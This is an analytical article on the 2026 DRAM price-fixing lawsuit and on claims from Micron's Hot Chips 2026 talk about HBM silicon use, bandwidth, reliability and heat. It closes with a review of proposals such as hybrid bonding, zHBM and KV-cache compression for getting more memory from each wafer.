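In June 2026, 17 American consumers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, accusing them of fixing the supply and price of DRAM. They allege that the companies have restricted the supply of ordinary memory since 2022, using HBM as a pretext, and that this raised prices by about 700% over four years, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026). Their complaint, quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026), accuses the three of having "coordinated a pivot to HBM and exit from DDR3 and DDR4". The plaintiffs cite Micron's decision to close its consumer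 brand, Crucial, when consumer memory was more profitable than ever.

In the 2000s, Samsung paid a $300 million criminal fine for fixing DRAM prices, Hynix (now SK hynix) paid $185 million, and more than a dozen executives went to prison in the United States. Micron admitted taking part but avoided prosecution by being the first to cooperate. According to Tom's Hardware, consumers sued the same three companies in 2018 after prices doubled in 2016 and 2017. A court dismissed the suit in 2020, and an appeals court agreed in 2022 that lawful, independent decisions were the more likely explanation.

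The three companies asked the court to dismiss the new case too. The judge refused, finding collusion plausible and comparing the chipmakers to "hawks flying in formation", as Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* reported. The ruling lets the case go ahead but doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

Mehrotra said in December 2025 that Micron was "disappointed to be unable to meet demand" despite significant efforts, and forecast about 20% more DRAM bits for 2026. That forecast growth counts against the simplest version of the accusation, that total supply shrank. But the plaintiffs' claim is about ordinary DRAM, and it has some support. TrendForce attributed part of the rise in consumer DRAM prices in mid-2026 to "disciplined production cuts by leading memory manufacturers".

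Each company also had its own reasons to do what the plaintiffs describe. Server customers were paying more than PC buyers and signing longer contracts, so a maker with a fixed number of wafers would leave the consumer market even if its rivals stayed. Makers that kept producing HBM after DDR5 became more profitable had annual contracts to fulfil. To win under American antitrust law, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to act together, not just that they made the same profitable choice.

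## August 2026: Micron's Hot Chips talk and how well its claims hold up

Sreeramaneni's talk on 23 August 2026, "Evolving memory architectures for AI", was an overview for chip engineers. Hot Chips listed it second in the morning's memory tutorial, after a talk by Jim Handy, an analyst at the research firm Objective Analysis. Sreeramaneni began with why AI developers want larger models, then moved on to HBM's design, reliability and cooling. Sreeramaneni covered how much silicon HBM requires on one slide and in at least one answer to a question.

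The organisers are charging for the slides and recordings until mid-December 2026, so most of what outsiders know comes from reporters who attended. Their accounts agree on the numbers but not always on how firmly Sreeramaneni stated the conclusions.

### A ratio of three, for HBM3E

According to the slide, HBM3E needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same capacity. Sreeramaneni also specified HBM3E when he spoke, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of the press dropped this qualification. Cailian Press' *美光研究员警告：内存墙依然存在 HBM无法跟上计算速度的提升* (2026) applied the threefold figure to current HBM in general. So did TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026), right after describing a package with HBM4. Micron had been shipping HBM4 for about half a year by then, and has said only that HBM4's ratio is above three.

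Micron has used the figure of three for HBM3E since March 2024. The figure remains plausible given the earlier estimates of die size and yield, and the reports of the talk add nothing to those estimates.

Handy, an analyst who doesn't work for a memory maker, gave the same figure that morning. According to Deep News' *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates*, Handy said a wafer of HBM yields a third as many gigabytes as a wafer of standard DDR memory. Handy could easily have got the number from the makers, so it may not be independent confirmation.

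Tom's Hardware also reported that Sreeramaneni said the gap can't be closed without giving up performance, which Micron won't do. That is probably true of closing the gap completely, since most of the extra die area goes to circuits that provide bandwidth. But better yields would narrow the gap with no loss of speed, so the claim is too strong if it means the gap can't narrow at all.

Error correction may lower the ratio for servers. HBM stores its correction bits on the DRAM dies. HBM3 and later versions have 16 extra bits for every 256 bits of data, plus a separate correction code inside each die, according to ServeTheHome. DDR5 dies also have some correction of their own, but server modules carry extra chips for it, usually an eighth to a quarter more than a PC module has. If Micron's comparison leaves out those chips, a ratio of 3 falls to between 2.4 and 2.7 for server memory. Most PC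 modules don't have them, so the ratio for PCs would stay at 3.

### "Definitely not getting better"

When asked whether newer parts narrow the gap, Sreeramaneni said it was "definitely not getting better", which would also be true if the ratio stayed at three. But Tom's Hardware also reported a stronger claim, that the penalty grows with each generation as data lines get faster, banks are added, stacks get taller and dies get larger. ServeTheHome's slide-by-slide account gives a ratio only for HBM3E, so the headline claim of growth seems to come from spoken remarks.

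Some causes on that list are more convincing than others. Faster data lines and twice as many banks take up room on a die. Taller stacks, which Cailian Press also reported as a cause, hardly affect wafers per bit, because the added layers also store data.

Larger HBM dies raise the ratio only if their area grows faster than their capacity, and only if DDR5 dies don't grow in the same way. An 8 GB stack of HBM2 had eight dies of 1 GB each, and Micron's HBM4 dies hold 3 GB. An HBM4 die could be twice the size of an HBM2 die and still use a third less silicon per bit.

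The same caution applies to the slides that Samsung's Sangwook Han showed later that morning. According to ServeTheHome, they traced the growth of the PHY, the circuits that exchange signals with the processor, from HBM2 to HBM4. *HBM der Zukunft* (Rißka, 2026), a report for the German site ComputerBase, covered that part of the talk under a heading that translates as "HBM chips and PHYs keep getting bigger".

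This doesn't confirm Micron's claim, because the PHY sits on the base die, which has room to spare, so it can grow without using more silicon. Samsung also expects more advanced logic processes to shrink the PHY in HBM5. Its remarks on TSVs are more relevant, because it listed their number and spacing, on the DRAM dies as well as the base die, among the limits on bandwidth. That supports Micron's explanation of why dies should grow, but the remarks don't include a DRAM die area for any generation.

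The case for a rising ratio still rests on a good physical argument and Micron's word. Comparing the areas of Micron's HBM3E and HBM4 dies would do a lot to settle it. The dies have the same capacity and node, so any difference in area directly changes the ratio. TechInsights has examined the HBM3E dies. If the HBM4 die and its base die were each 10% larger and yields were unchanged, a ratio of 3 for HBM3E would mean 3.3 for HBM4.

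### Compute, bandwidth and the memory wall

According to another slide, AI chips' arithmetic speed grows about threefold every two years, while HBM's bandwidth grows less than twofold. If bandwidth exactly doubled, arithmetic speed would still outgrow it by a factor of 1.5 every two years, or 7.6 in a decade. A program that could just keep a processor busy at the start of the decade would leave a new one idle about seven-eighths of the time at the end.

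The slide resembles the earlier estimate by Gholami and colleagues. In *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found slower growth, with arithmetic speed doubling every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every 4.1 years. Their arithmetic rate is for 32-bit numbers, so it excludes the gains from using shorter numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply. Those gains account for much of the speed-up in AI chips.

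Nvidia's specifications give a more recent comparison, using 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

| GPU | Year | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |

Between the A100 and the H100, arithmetic speed grew 3.2-fold and bandwidth 1.7-fold, which fits the pattern on Micron's slide. Over the next two years the gap stopped growing, as arithmetic speed increased 2.3-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold. Wccftech's *Samsung Unveils HBM4E Memory* (2026) lists a bandwidth of up to 22 TB per second for Rubin, the 2026 GPU that uses HBM4. That is 2.75 times the B200's bandwidth. Nvidia says Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200's generation at training with 4-bit numbers, so by that measure arithmetic speed again grew faster than bandwidth.

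The next table turns these trends into rates of growth per two years.

| Basis | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Gap after two years | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's slide, with bandwidth at 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Gholami and colleagues | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 23 |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia, A100 to B200 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

In all four, arithmetic grows faster, so the direction of Micron's claim is well supported. The size of the gap is uncertain because small differences in the yearly rates compound into anything from a fourfold to a 23-fold gap over ten years.

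Bandwidth per GPU is also an imperfect test of the slide's claim, because GPU makers can add stacks. The H100 has five and the B200 has eight. HBM bandwidth per stack rose from 128 GB per second in 2013 to 2,800 in Micron's HBM4, a 22-fold increase in 13 years, or 1.6-fold every two years. "Less than twofold" is therefore right over the long run, but not for the latest step. Micron advertises HBM4 as having 2.3 times the bandwidth of its HBM3E, which entered volume production only about two years earlier.

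Sreeramaneni seems to have been more careful about this than some of the coverage. Fireside Alpha quotes Sreeramaneni as saying that HBM's growth is "more like 2x every two years" and that the memory wall is "maybe getting worse". Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that the wall is "getting worse", and Cailian Press reported a widening bottleneck. Sreeramaneni's "maybe" fits the evidence better, at least for the years since 2022.

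Whatever the exact rate, the gap helps explain why the silicon cost is so hard to bring down. GPU makers that are short of bandwidth ask for faster stacks, which take more silicon per bit, and for more stacks, which increases the number of bits they buy.

### Ninety per cent of the silicon

Sreeramaneni's most striking picture showed a package with two GPU dies and eight 12-layer stacks of HBM4. He said the memory has about eight times as much silicon as the GPUs, or about 90% of the total (eight-ninths is 89%). Rubin has this configuration. Wccftech describes its planned successor, Rubin Ultra, as doubling it to four GPU dies and 16 stacks, and Rubin's 288 GB of memory is what eight 36 GB stacks hold.

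The eight stacks contain 104 memory dies, counting the base dies. The transcript gives each GPU's size as "maybe a reticle field dimension", the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. That area is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, so two GPUs of that size total 1,716 square millimetres.

Since nobody has published the area of an HBM4 die, the table covers three possible sizes, on the assumption that the base die is as large as the DRAM dies.

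| Assumed size of each memory die | Area per die (mm²) | Memory ÷ GPU silicon | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a 24-gigabit DDR5 die | 57 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 1.5 times DDR5, the low estimate for HBM3E | 86 | 5.2 | 84% |
| As large as SK hynix's HBM4 package | 136 | 8.2 | 89% |

"About 90%" is therefore at the top of the possible range, though not far from any realistic value. Even if HBM dies were no bigger than DDR5 dies (the first row), memory would still be more than three-quarters of the silicon. The 90% figure comes mostly from the large number of memory dies in the package, so it is weak evidence for the silicon penalty, although several reports put the two claims side by side.

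The factor of eight is more informative than the percentage, because it can be turned around to estimate the size of a die.

| Size of each GPU die (mm²) | Memory silicon at eight times the GPUs (mm²) | Area per memory die (mm²) | Relative to DDR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 12,000 | 115 | 2.0 |
| 814, the size of the H100 | 13,024 | 125 | 2.2 |
| 858, the largest possible | 13,728 | 132 | 2.3 |

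If Sreeramaneni meant full-size GPUs literally, an HBM4 die is about 2.3 times as large as the equivalent DDR5 die. In December 2023, Micron said an HBM3E die was "roughly twice" as large. With the same allowance for yield and base dies as before, the 2.3 figure would make HBM4's trade ratio about 3.5, which agrees well with "greater than 3". But Sreeramaneni called the picture a "cartoon" and said "maybe" about the GPU's size, and slightly smaller GPUs would make the HBM4 die only twice as large. The slide's total of just over 12,000 square millimetres fits the smaller GPUs better, if it refers to the memory alone. The estimate is too rough to count as evidence of a rise from HBM3E to HBM4.

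Because the dies are stacked, eight stacks with SK hynix's dimensions cover only about 1,090 square millimetres of the package, less than the two GPUs do, but the factory still has to make every layer. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. At 12,000 square millimetres per package, it could supply memory for fewer than six packages, even if every die worked and no area were lost at the round edge. The same 288 GB of DDR5 would take about 5,500 square millimetres, so a wafer could supply nearly 13 times 288 GB.

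### HBM failures in Llama 3's training

Sreeramaneni cited Meta's training of Llama 3 as an example of the effects of unreliable memory. HBM problems caused 17% of the unplanned interruptions, according to 황's (2026) report for the South Korean site iNews24, *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM*.

The number comes from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over a 54-day period, training of the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, stopped 466 times on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected.

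| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| HBM3 memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 78 | 19% |

(The shares here follow from the counts. Meta's paper prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its own count of 148.)

Micron's 17% figure is accurate. HBM failures were the second-largest cause of interruptions, stopping the job once every 18 hours on average. Training on this scale is unusually sensitive to faults because the GPUs work in step, so a failure in one can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. Even so, Meta kept effective training time above 90%.

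Individual stacks were quite reliable. Each H100 has five, so the cluster had about 82,000, and 72 interruptions in 54 days is roughly one for every 1,100 stacks. At that rate, a single GPU would average about 34 years between HBM failures. The servers' ordinary memory caused only two interruptions, but HBM is used much more heavily during training, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

The GPU failed more often than the memory, relative to its size. Each of the H100's five memory stacks has eight DRAM dies and a base die. At the density that SemiAnalysis lists for SK hynix's HBM3, a 16-gigabit die takes up 100 square millimetres, so the 45 memory dies have about 4,500 square millimetres of silicon, compared with the GPU's 814. Memory was therefore around 85% of the silicon in the package, yet it caused half as many interruptions as faulty GPUs. Per square millimetre, it failed about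 a tenth as often. Some of the faults that Meta attributed to the GPU may have been in the packaging or the memory, but most of them would have to be misattributed to change this conclusion.

The figures also describe HBM3, which is older than the generations in Micron's talk. Micron never mass-produced HBM3 and went directly to HBM3E. The stacks in an H100 have eight layers, while those in Sreeramaneni's example have twelve, so each stack has 50% more dies that could fail. Meta's paper doesn't show whether HBM4 fails more or less often per die.

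### Heat at the bottom of the stack

An HBM stack is hottest at the bottom, and the cooling plate sits on top. Some reports said the bottom layers produce the most heat. Deep News more specifically names the base die as one of the hottest regions. A DRAM die low in the stack produces no more heat than an equally busy one higher up, but it gets hotter because it is closer to the base die and further from the cooling plate.

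A simplified calculation shows how height affects this. Suppose the base die produces heat B, each of n DRAM dies produces heat D, and all of it leaves through the top. If each layer resists the flow of heat by an amount r, the base die is hotter than the top of the stack by

$$\Delta T = r\left(nB + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}D\right)$$

The first part is the base die's heat crossing all n layers. The second is the heat from each DRAM die crossing only the layers above that die. If the base die produces ten times as much heat as one DRAM die, going from 12 layers to 16 raises the total heat by 18%, from 22 units to 26, but raises the temperature difference by 51%, from 186 to 280.

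This assumes that r stays the same, but in practice it falls. SK hynix's Jaesik Lee, who spoke in the same session, described a 16-layer HBM3E test stack with dies about 10% thinner than in the 12-layer version and gaps about half as wide. The filling in the gaps conducts heat much less well than silicon, so narrowing the gaps lowers r considerably. In the example, a one-third reduction in r would cancel the increase. A manufacturer can therefore add layers without making the stack hotter, but it has to work with thinner dies and fill narrower gaps.

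Speed is harder to compensate for. In the formula, doubling the heat from every die doubles the temperature difference, and by the earlier estimate, an HBM4 stack at full speed may draw up to 1.8 times as much power as an HBM3E stack. In its slides, Samsung projected that power density would rise from 0.5 watts per square millimetre to over 2.0 as interface speed roughly doubles between HBM4E and HBM5.

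The point about heat is the best supported in the talk. According to ServeTheHome, SK hynix also treats the interface area as a hot spot and is designing a dedicated path to carry heat out of it. Three competitors with different products described a similar problem on the same morning, and none of them gains from telling customers that its memory is hard to cool.

Heat affects the silicon cost only indirectly. DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so the chip has to refresh them more often, which uses power and leaves less time for reading data. Designers can respond by adding banks or widening the power wiring, both of which take up area. A maker that limits stacks to 12 layers to keep them cool needs more stacks for the same capacity than one that builds 16-layer stacks, but it uses about as many wafers per bit.

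### How the press covered the talk

Tom's Hardware focused its headline on silicon, while the South Korean and Chinese reports led with the memory wall. Cailian Press mentioned wafers further down in its report, as an important reason for the memory shortage to continue. TrendForce's news desk, which summarized other outlets' coverage two days after the talk, put the Llama 3 figure in its headline.

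Specialists who came to hear about future products were less impressed. Rißka called the talk the least spectacular of the three by memory makers and headed that part of the article "Geschichtsstunde statt Ausblick" (a history lesson instead of an outlook). Rißka credited Micron with a good overview of HBM's development up to HBM4 but complained that it offered no real preview of HBM4E or HBM5. Micron mentioned optical links, glass substrates and cooling but didn't explain what any of them would mean for its own products.

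One slide showed capacity, bandwidth and energy efficiency from HBM2E to HBM5, but its vertical axis had no numbers, as ServeTheHome's reporter pointed out.

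## 2026 proposals for getting more from each wafer

Micron's Hot Chips talk presented new ways of joining dies as a remedy for heat, not as a way to save silicon. SK hynix and Samsung described their own plans in more detail the same morning. Most of these would make HBM faster, cooler or taller, and few would reduce the wafers it takes. HBM's total wafer use is the product of two numbers:

HBM wafers = HBM bits that customers buy × wafers per HBM bit

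The trade ratio compares the wafer area needed per bit of HBM with the area needed per bit of DDR5. Smaller HBM dies or better yields would lower the ratio. Software and other kinds of memory can reduce only the amount of HBM needed.

| Proposal | Expected | Main effect | Likely effect on the trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining dies without solder | HBM5 at the earliest | Thinner joints, more connections | Up at first, perhaps down later |
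| Heat paths beside or inside the stack | HBM5 | Cooler memory | None directly |
| Custom base dies | From 2027 | More room on the GPU | Slightly down if they rescue faulty memory |
| Memory on top of the GPU | No date | More bandwidth, less power | Probably up |
| Compressing data in memory | Already possible | Fewer HBM bits per user | None |
| Other kinds of memory | Some on sale | Fewer HBM bits per user | None |

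### Why a stack can't be taller than 775 micrometres

An HBM4 stack, including its base die, can be at most 775 micrometres tall. Jaesik Lee of SK hynix explained why in a talk covered by Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Before attaching the cooling plate, the packaging company grinds the tops of the GPU and the memory stacks down to bare silicon. The GPU comes from a wafer 775 micrometres thick, so a taller stack would stick up above it.

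More layers therefore require thinner dies and narrower gaps. The table divides the permitted height equally among the layers, counting the base die as one layer and each gap as part of a layer.

| Stack | Height limit (micrometres) | Room per layer (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, 12 DRAM dies | 720 | 55 |
| HBM4, 12 DRAM dies | 775 | 60 |
| HBM4, 16 DRAM dies | 775 | 46 |
| 20 DRAM dies, same limit | 775 | 37 |
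| 20 DRAM dies, higher limit | 900 | 43 |
| 20 DRAM dies, highest limit under discussion | 1,000 | 48 |

(Tom's Hardware puts the DRAM dies in SK hynix's 16-layer HBM4 at around 50 micrometres. Sixteen of those would already be 800 micrometres tall, so the real dies must be thinner.)

The last two rows are proposals. TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) said in April that the higher limit, about 900 micrometres, might start with HBM4E. By July, limits of 900 to 1,000 micrometres were under discussion for 20-layer HBM5, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026). Either limit would give a 20-layer stack about as much room per layer as a 16-layer stack has now. Package designers would then have to use the same plate to cool a GPU and the taller stack next to it.

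Adding layers would still hardly change the number of wafers needed per bit, because going from 12 layers to 20 only reduces the base die's share of the overhead from about 8% to 5%.

### Joining dies with solder and without it

SK hynix still joins the dies with a method it calls mass reflow-molded underfill, which melts all the solder bumps in a stack at once and then fills the gaps between the dies with a material that hardens. Lee said the main manufacturing challenge with a 16-layer stack is filling its narrower gaps while keeping such thin dies from warping.

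Hybrid bonding removes the bumps and the gaps. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) describes how it works. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces until their height varies by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, with copper pads a few nanometres lower than the surrounding insulator. The insulators stick together on contact. Heating the stack to 200 to 300°C then expands the copper until the pads meet and join.

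A particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart and break many connections. If polishing removes too much copper, the pads may not meet. Chipmakers already use hybrid bonding in volume for processors, including some of AMD's, but an HBM stack needs a dozen or more good bonds on top of each other.

Bonding is also slow when dies are tested first, because a machine then has to place them one at a time, at about 1,600 to 2,000 an hour. HBM makers want to test first because the fastest method, bonding two whole wafers and cutting them up afterwards, joins defective dies to good ones. A GPU package with eight 16-layer stacks has 128 DRAM dies, so at that rate one machine could place the memory for only 12 to 16 packages an hour.

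The planned start date for hybrid bonding has slipped several times. In 2024 Samsung considered it essential for stacks of 16 layers or more, according to TrendForce. JEDEC then raised the height limit for HBM4 from 720 to 775 micrometres, and SK hynix built its 16-layer HBM4 with solder. Customers were qualifying that product in August 2026. Lee said hybrid bonding wouldn't be ready for HBM4E either, so HBM5 is the earliest candidate. In September SK hynix said it would adopt the method only once yield and product lifetime were good enough, according to 헤럴드경제's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026). Chiang (2026) reported in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* that even HBM5 may be too early, because of the cost and the difficulty of controlling the process.

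Micron is developing what it calls fusion bonding. The term usually means joining two smooth insulating surfaces directly, while hybrid bonding also joins the copper in the same step. TrendForce reported that Micron's version has connections less than 10 micrometres apart and fewer insulating layers between dies, so heat escapes more easily. Micron gave no yield, date or wafer saving for it.

### Whether better bonding would save wafers

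Hybrid bonding could shrink the dies by letting the vertical wires (TSVs) sit closer together. By the earlier estimate, 20,000 TSVs at a spacing of 40 micrometres take up about 32 square millimetres of each die. According to SK hynix slides described by ServeTheHome, hybrid bonding can bring the spacing between connections below 18 micrometres. If TSVs could be that close too, 20,000 of them would take up about 6.5 square millimetres.

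The saving of about 25 square millimetres is a fifth of a 125-square-millimetre die, the middle estimate for HBM4. It would cut a trade ratio from 3.5 to 2.8. The actual saving would almost certainly be smaller, because the full saving requires the holes themselves to shrink, and designers want finer connections so that they can fit more of them. SK hynix promotes hybrid bonding for higher performance, stacks of 20 or more layers and better cooling, but does not mention smaller dies.

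Poor yields could easily cancel the gain. If 80% of 16-layer stacks work with solder, each layer succeeds 98.6% of the time. Hybrid bonding that saved a fifth of the silicon would still use as many wafers per bit as solder if only 64% of its stacks worked. That would happen if the success rate per layer fell to 97.2%, a drop of less than 1.5 percentage points.

Zafar reports in *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack* that SK hynix has built a working 12-layer stack with hybrid bonding but wouldn't disclose the yield. Kim Jong-hoon, a technical leader at SK hynix, said the company was still raising the yield enough for mass production. The first hybrid-bonded products would therefore probably use more wafers per bit than soldered ones. Later products might use fewer, partly because removing the gaps between dies leaves room for thicker dies, which break less easily.

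Ordinary process improvements have so far done more to increase output per wafer. TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) cites South Korean press reports that Samsung's HBM4 yield was 80% in August, up from below 60% in February. If those figures are right, six months of improvements gave Samsung at least a third more good stacks from the same number of dies, with its existing bonding method. It's unclear from the reports which manufacturing steps the yield covers, so the improvement can't be converted directly into a lower trade ratio. SK hynix's reported yield was also in the 80% range.

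Delaying hybrid bonding may itself increase silicon use. TrendForce's July article relays a report from the South Korean news agency Newsis that manufacturers are making dies larger instead of adopting the technology. A larger die raises the trade ratio if its capacity stays the same, but not necessarily if it also holds more data.

### Cooling the hottest part of the stack

Samsung's heat-path block carries heat away from the PHY, the interface circuits where the base die gets hottest. According to ServeTheHome, Samsung says the block lowers peak temperature by more than 35% if it covers over half the PHY. SK hynix's version, iHBM, puts a material that conducts heat but not electricity near the same spot. SK hynix says this reduces thermal resistance by over 30%. The percentages measure different things, so readers can't use them to judge which design works better.

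Both companies plan to introduce the technology with HBM5, according to The Korea Times (2026). Lee said SK hynix couldn't add its heat blocks to any generation already in design, so they won't help the memory now going into AI servers.

Neither method makes a DRAM die smaller, so a wafer still holds the same number of bits. Their effect on bonding may be more important. Better heat dissipation is one of the main reasons to adopt hybrid bonding, so a cheaper way to get it lets manufacturers keep using solder and avoid hybrid bonding's early yield losses.

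### Moving work into the base die

Samsung wants to sell custom base dies that use the spare room among the wiring to do some of the GPU's work, with ordinary DRAM dies stacked on top.

The first step replaces the large standard PHY with a smaller interface designed for short distances between dies. The second moves the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, from the GPU to the base die. This frees space on the GPU, which is already close to the largest area a chipmaking machine can print. Samsung's technology chief, Song Jai-hyuk, said experiments with the new interface had cut power consumption by more than half, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Accelerates Preparation of Next-Generation Products Including cHBM and zHBM*. Tom's Hardware reports that samples of custom base dies on Samsung's 2-nanometre process are due in 2027.

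These changes leave the DRAM dies and their area the same. Shrinking the base die might not change the trade ratio either, because Samsung makes that die on a logic line rather than from DRAM wafers. The freed space on the GPU could also increase demand for HBM, because a customer that fills that space with arithmetic units will need more bandwidth to keep them busy.

Samsung's proposal for repairing faulty memory is more promising. A DRAM die with too many faults in one place runs out of spare rows to replace the bad ones. Samsung would put a small amount of SRAM, the fast memory used in processor caches, on the base die and redirect requests for faulty cells to it. All the channels could share this SRAM. Samsung gave no figure for the improvement in yield, but if the share of good stacks rose from 80% to 85%, for example, each HBM bit would take 6% less wafer area, and a trade ratio of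 3.3 would fall to 3.1.

A custom base die could also connect to cheaper memory outside the package. Samsung says this connection would be faster than PCIe, the usual connector for expansion cards. Data the GPU needs less often could then move out of HBM. In a further step, the base die would do some calculations itself and send only the results to the GPU. Samsung acknowledges that limited space and extra heat make that difficult.

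### Memory on top of the processor

Samsung's most ambitious proposal, zHBM, puts the DRAM stack directly on the GPU. The GPU takes over the base die's functions, and the interposer between GPU and memory is no longer needed. Data travels straight down through thousands of short connections spread across the die instead of through a narrow strip at the GPU's edge.

In Samsung's example, putting four zHBM stacks on a 1,200-watt GPU saves about 100 watts. TrendForce's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives zHBM's bandwidth as 230% greater than HBM4E's, which would make it 3.3 times as high. Financial News (2026) gives 2.3 times, and one of the two figures probably comes from misreading the percentage. Even at 2.3 times, four zHBM stacks would have as much bandwidth as nine HBM4E stacks. A customer who needed bandwidth but not capacity could therefore buy half as many stacks, although AI companies usually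 want both bandwidth and capacity.

Samsung says the design reduces the silicon footprint, but this refers to package area. The DRAM dies would have to deliver at least twice as much data as HBM4E dies, which in past generations has meant more banks and wider data paths. Removing the base die saves no DRAM wafers at Samsung, for the reason already given. The trade ratio would therefore probably go up.

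Samsung named bonding whole wafers together as one of zHBM's two key technologies in its talk. This method could increase wafer use much further because it would stack bad dies along with good ones. If 90% of dies work and none are repaired, each good 12-layer stack would take about three times as many wafers as one built from tested dies. Repair circuits would make some of the faulty stacks usable, and Samsung hasn't said what yield it expects.

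Futurum's *Samsung zHBM Stacks Memory on the GPU* (2026) considers heat the biggest obstacle to this design. The cooling plate sits above the memory, so about a kilowatt of heat from the GPU would have to pass through the heat-sensitive DRAM. Bonding a faulty stack to a GPU would also waste an expensive processor. Samsung has shown a concept model but hasn't given a production date.

### Compressing the key-value cache

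Software can reduce the number of HBM bits that each user takes up. The best target in long conversations is the key-value cache, the stored results for all the text so far. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each token therefore takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 500,000 tokens takes 164 GB. That is much longer than the 128,000 tokens Llama 3.1 was designed for, but Micron has used this length in its tests, and some newer models accept a million tokens.

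Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the cache. Going below 8 bits takes more care, because a few unusually large values can make simple rounding inaccurate. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) first applies a random rotation that spreads each vector's values more evenly, then rounds them. In the paper's tests on long-document tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 50.06 with both the full 16-bit cache and 3.5 bits per number, and 49.44 with 2.5 bits.

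The table applies these sizes to the 500,000-token example. The silicon column uses the earlier estimate of 12,000 square millimetres for 288 GB of HBM4. The last column shows how many such conversations fit in the 288 GB on Nvidia's Rubin alongside 140 GB of 16-bit parameters.

| Bits per number | Cache size | HBM4 silicon | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 164 GB | 6,800 mm² | 0 |
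| 8 | 82 GB | 3,400 mm² | 1 |
| 3.5 | 36 GB | 1,500 mm² | 4 |
| 2.5 | 26 GB | 1,100 mm² | 5 |

At 16 bits, one user's cache takes up almost a tenth of a wafer and doesn't fit on the GPU. At 3.5 bits, it fits into a single HBM4 stack. No hardware proposal for the next few years comes close to that saving. However, it is uncertain whether quality would hold up at 500,000 tokens, since those tests used much shorter documents.

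Another approach is to delete parts of the cache. *KVzip* (Kim et al., 2025) has a model reconstruct the original text from its own cache, then removes the entries that contributed least. This made the cache three to four times smaller with a negligible loss of accuracy, on texts of up to 170,000 tokens. Deletion is riskier than rounding, because a later question may concern a detail that seemed unimportant. KVzip tries to avoid this by choosing what to keep without using any particular question.

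Idle caches can be made even smaller. In *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*, Staniszewski and Łańcucki of Nvidia (2026) borrow techniques from image compression and report reductions of up to 20 times with little loss of accuracy. The GPU has to unpack the cache before it can continue the conversation, so the method helps most between a user's messages.

The savings from these methods don't simply multiply, because each method removes some of the redundancy that the others rely on. The methods also don't reduce the memory used by the parameters, which take up most of the memory when conversations are short.

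### Using other kinds of memory

The alternatives to HBM differ enormously in how much bandwidth they have for each gigabyte.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Bandwidth per GB | Silicon per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 36 GB | 2,816 | 78 | Over 3 times DDR5 |
| GDDR7 chip | 2 GB | 112 | 56 | About 1.7 times DDR5 |
| SOCAMM2 module | 256 GB | About 150 | 0.6 | Probably close to DDR5 |
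| High-bandwidth flash stack (planned) | 512 GB | 1,600 | 3 | Flash wafers, no DRAM |
| SRAM on Cerebras's WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000,000 | 480,000 | One whole logic wafer |

GDDR7, the current memory for graphics cards, may provide about 40% more bandwidth than HBM4 from the same wafer area. This assumes a wafer ratio of 1.7 for GDDR7, from the Commercial Times estimate of AI's DRAM needs, and 3.3 for HBM4. But each GDDR7 chip needs its own place on the circuit board and 32 fast data wires to the GPU. Matching the bandwidth of eight HBM4 stacks would take about 200 chips, while Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card has 16. GDDR7 also uses more energy per bit. It can replace HBM in smaller AI chips, or in chips that mostly read prompts, but not in the largest GPUs.

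SOCAMM2 modules hold low-power DRAM, the kind used in phones, and plug in next to a server's main processor. Burke (2026), in *Can Micron's Modular Memory Upgrade Help NVIDIA's CPUs Outperform?*, reports that Micron's largest module holds 256 GB, so eight of them give a processor 2 TB. SOCAMM2 modules use a third as much power as ordinary server modules.

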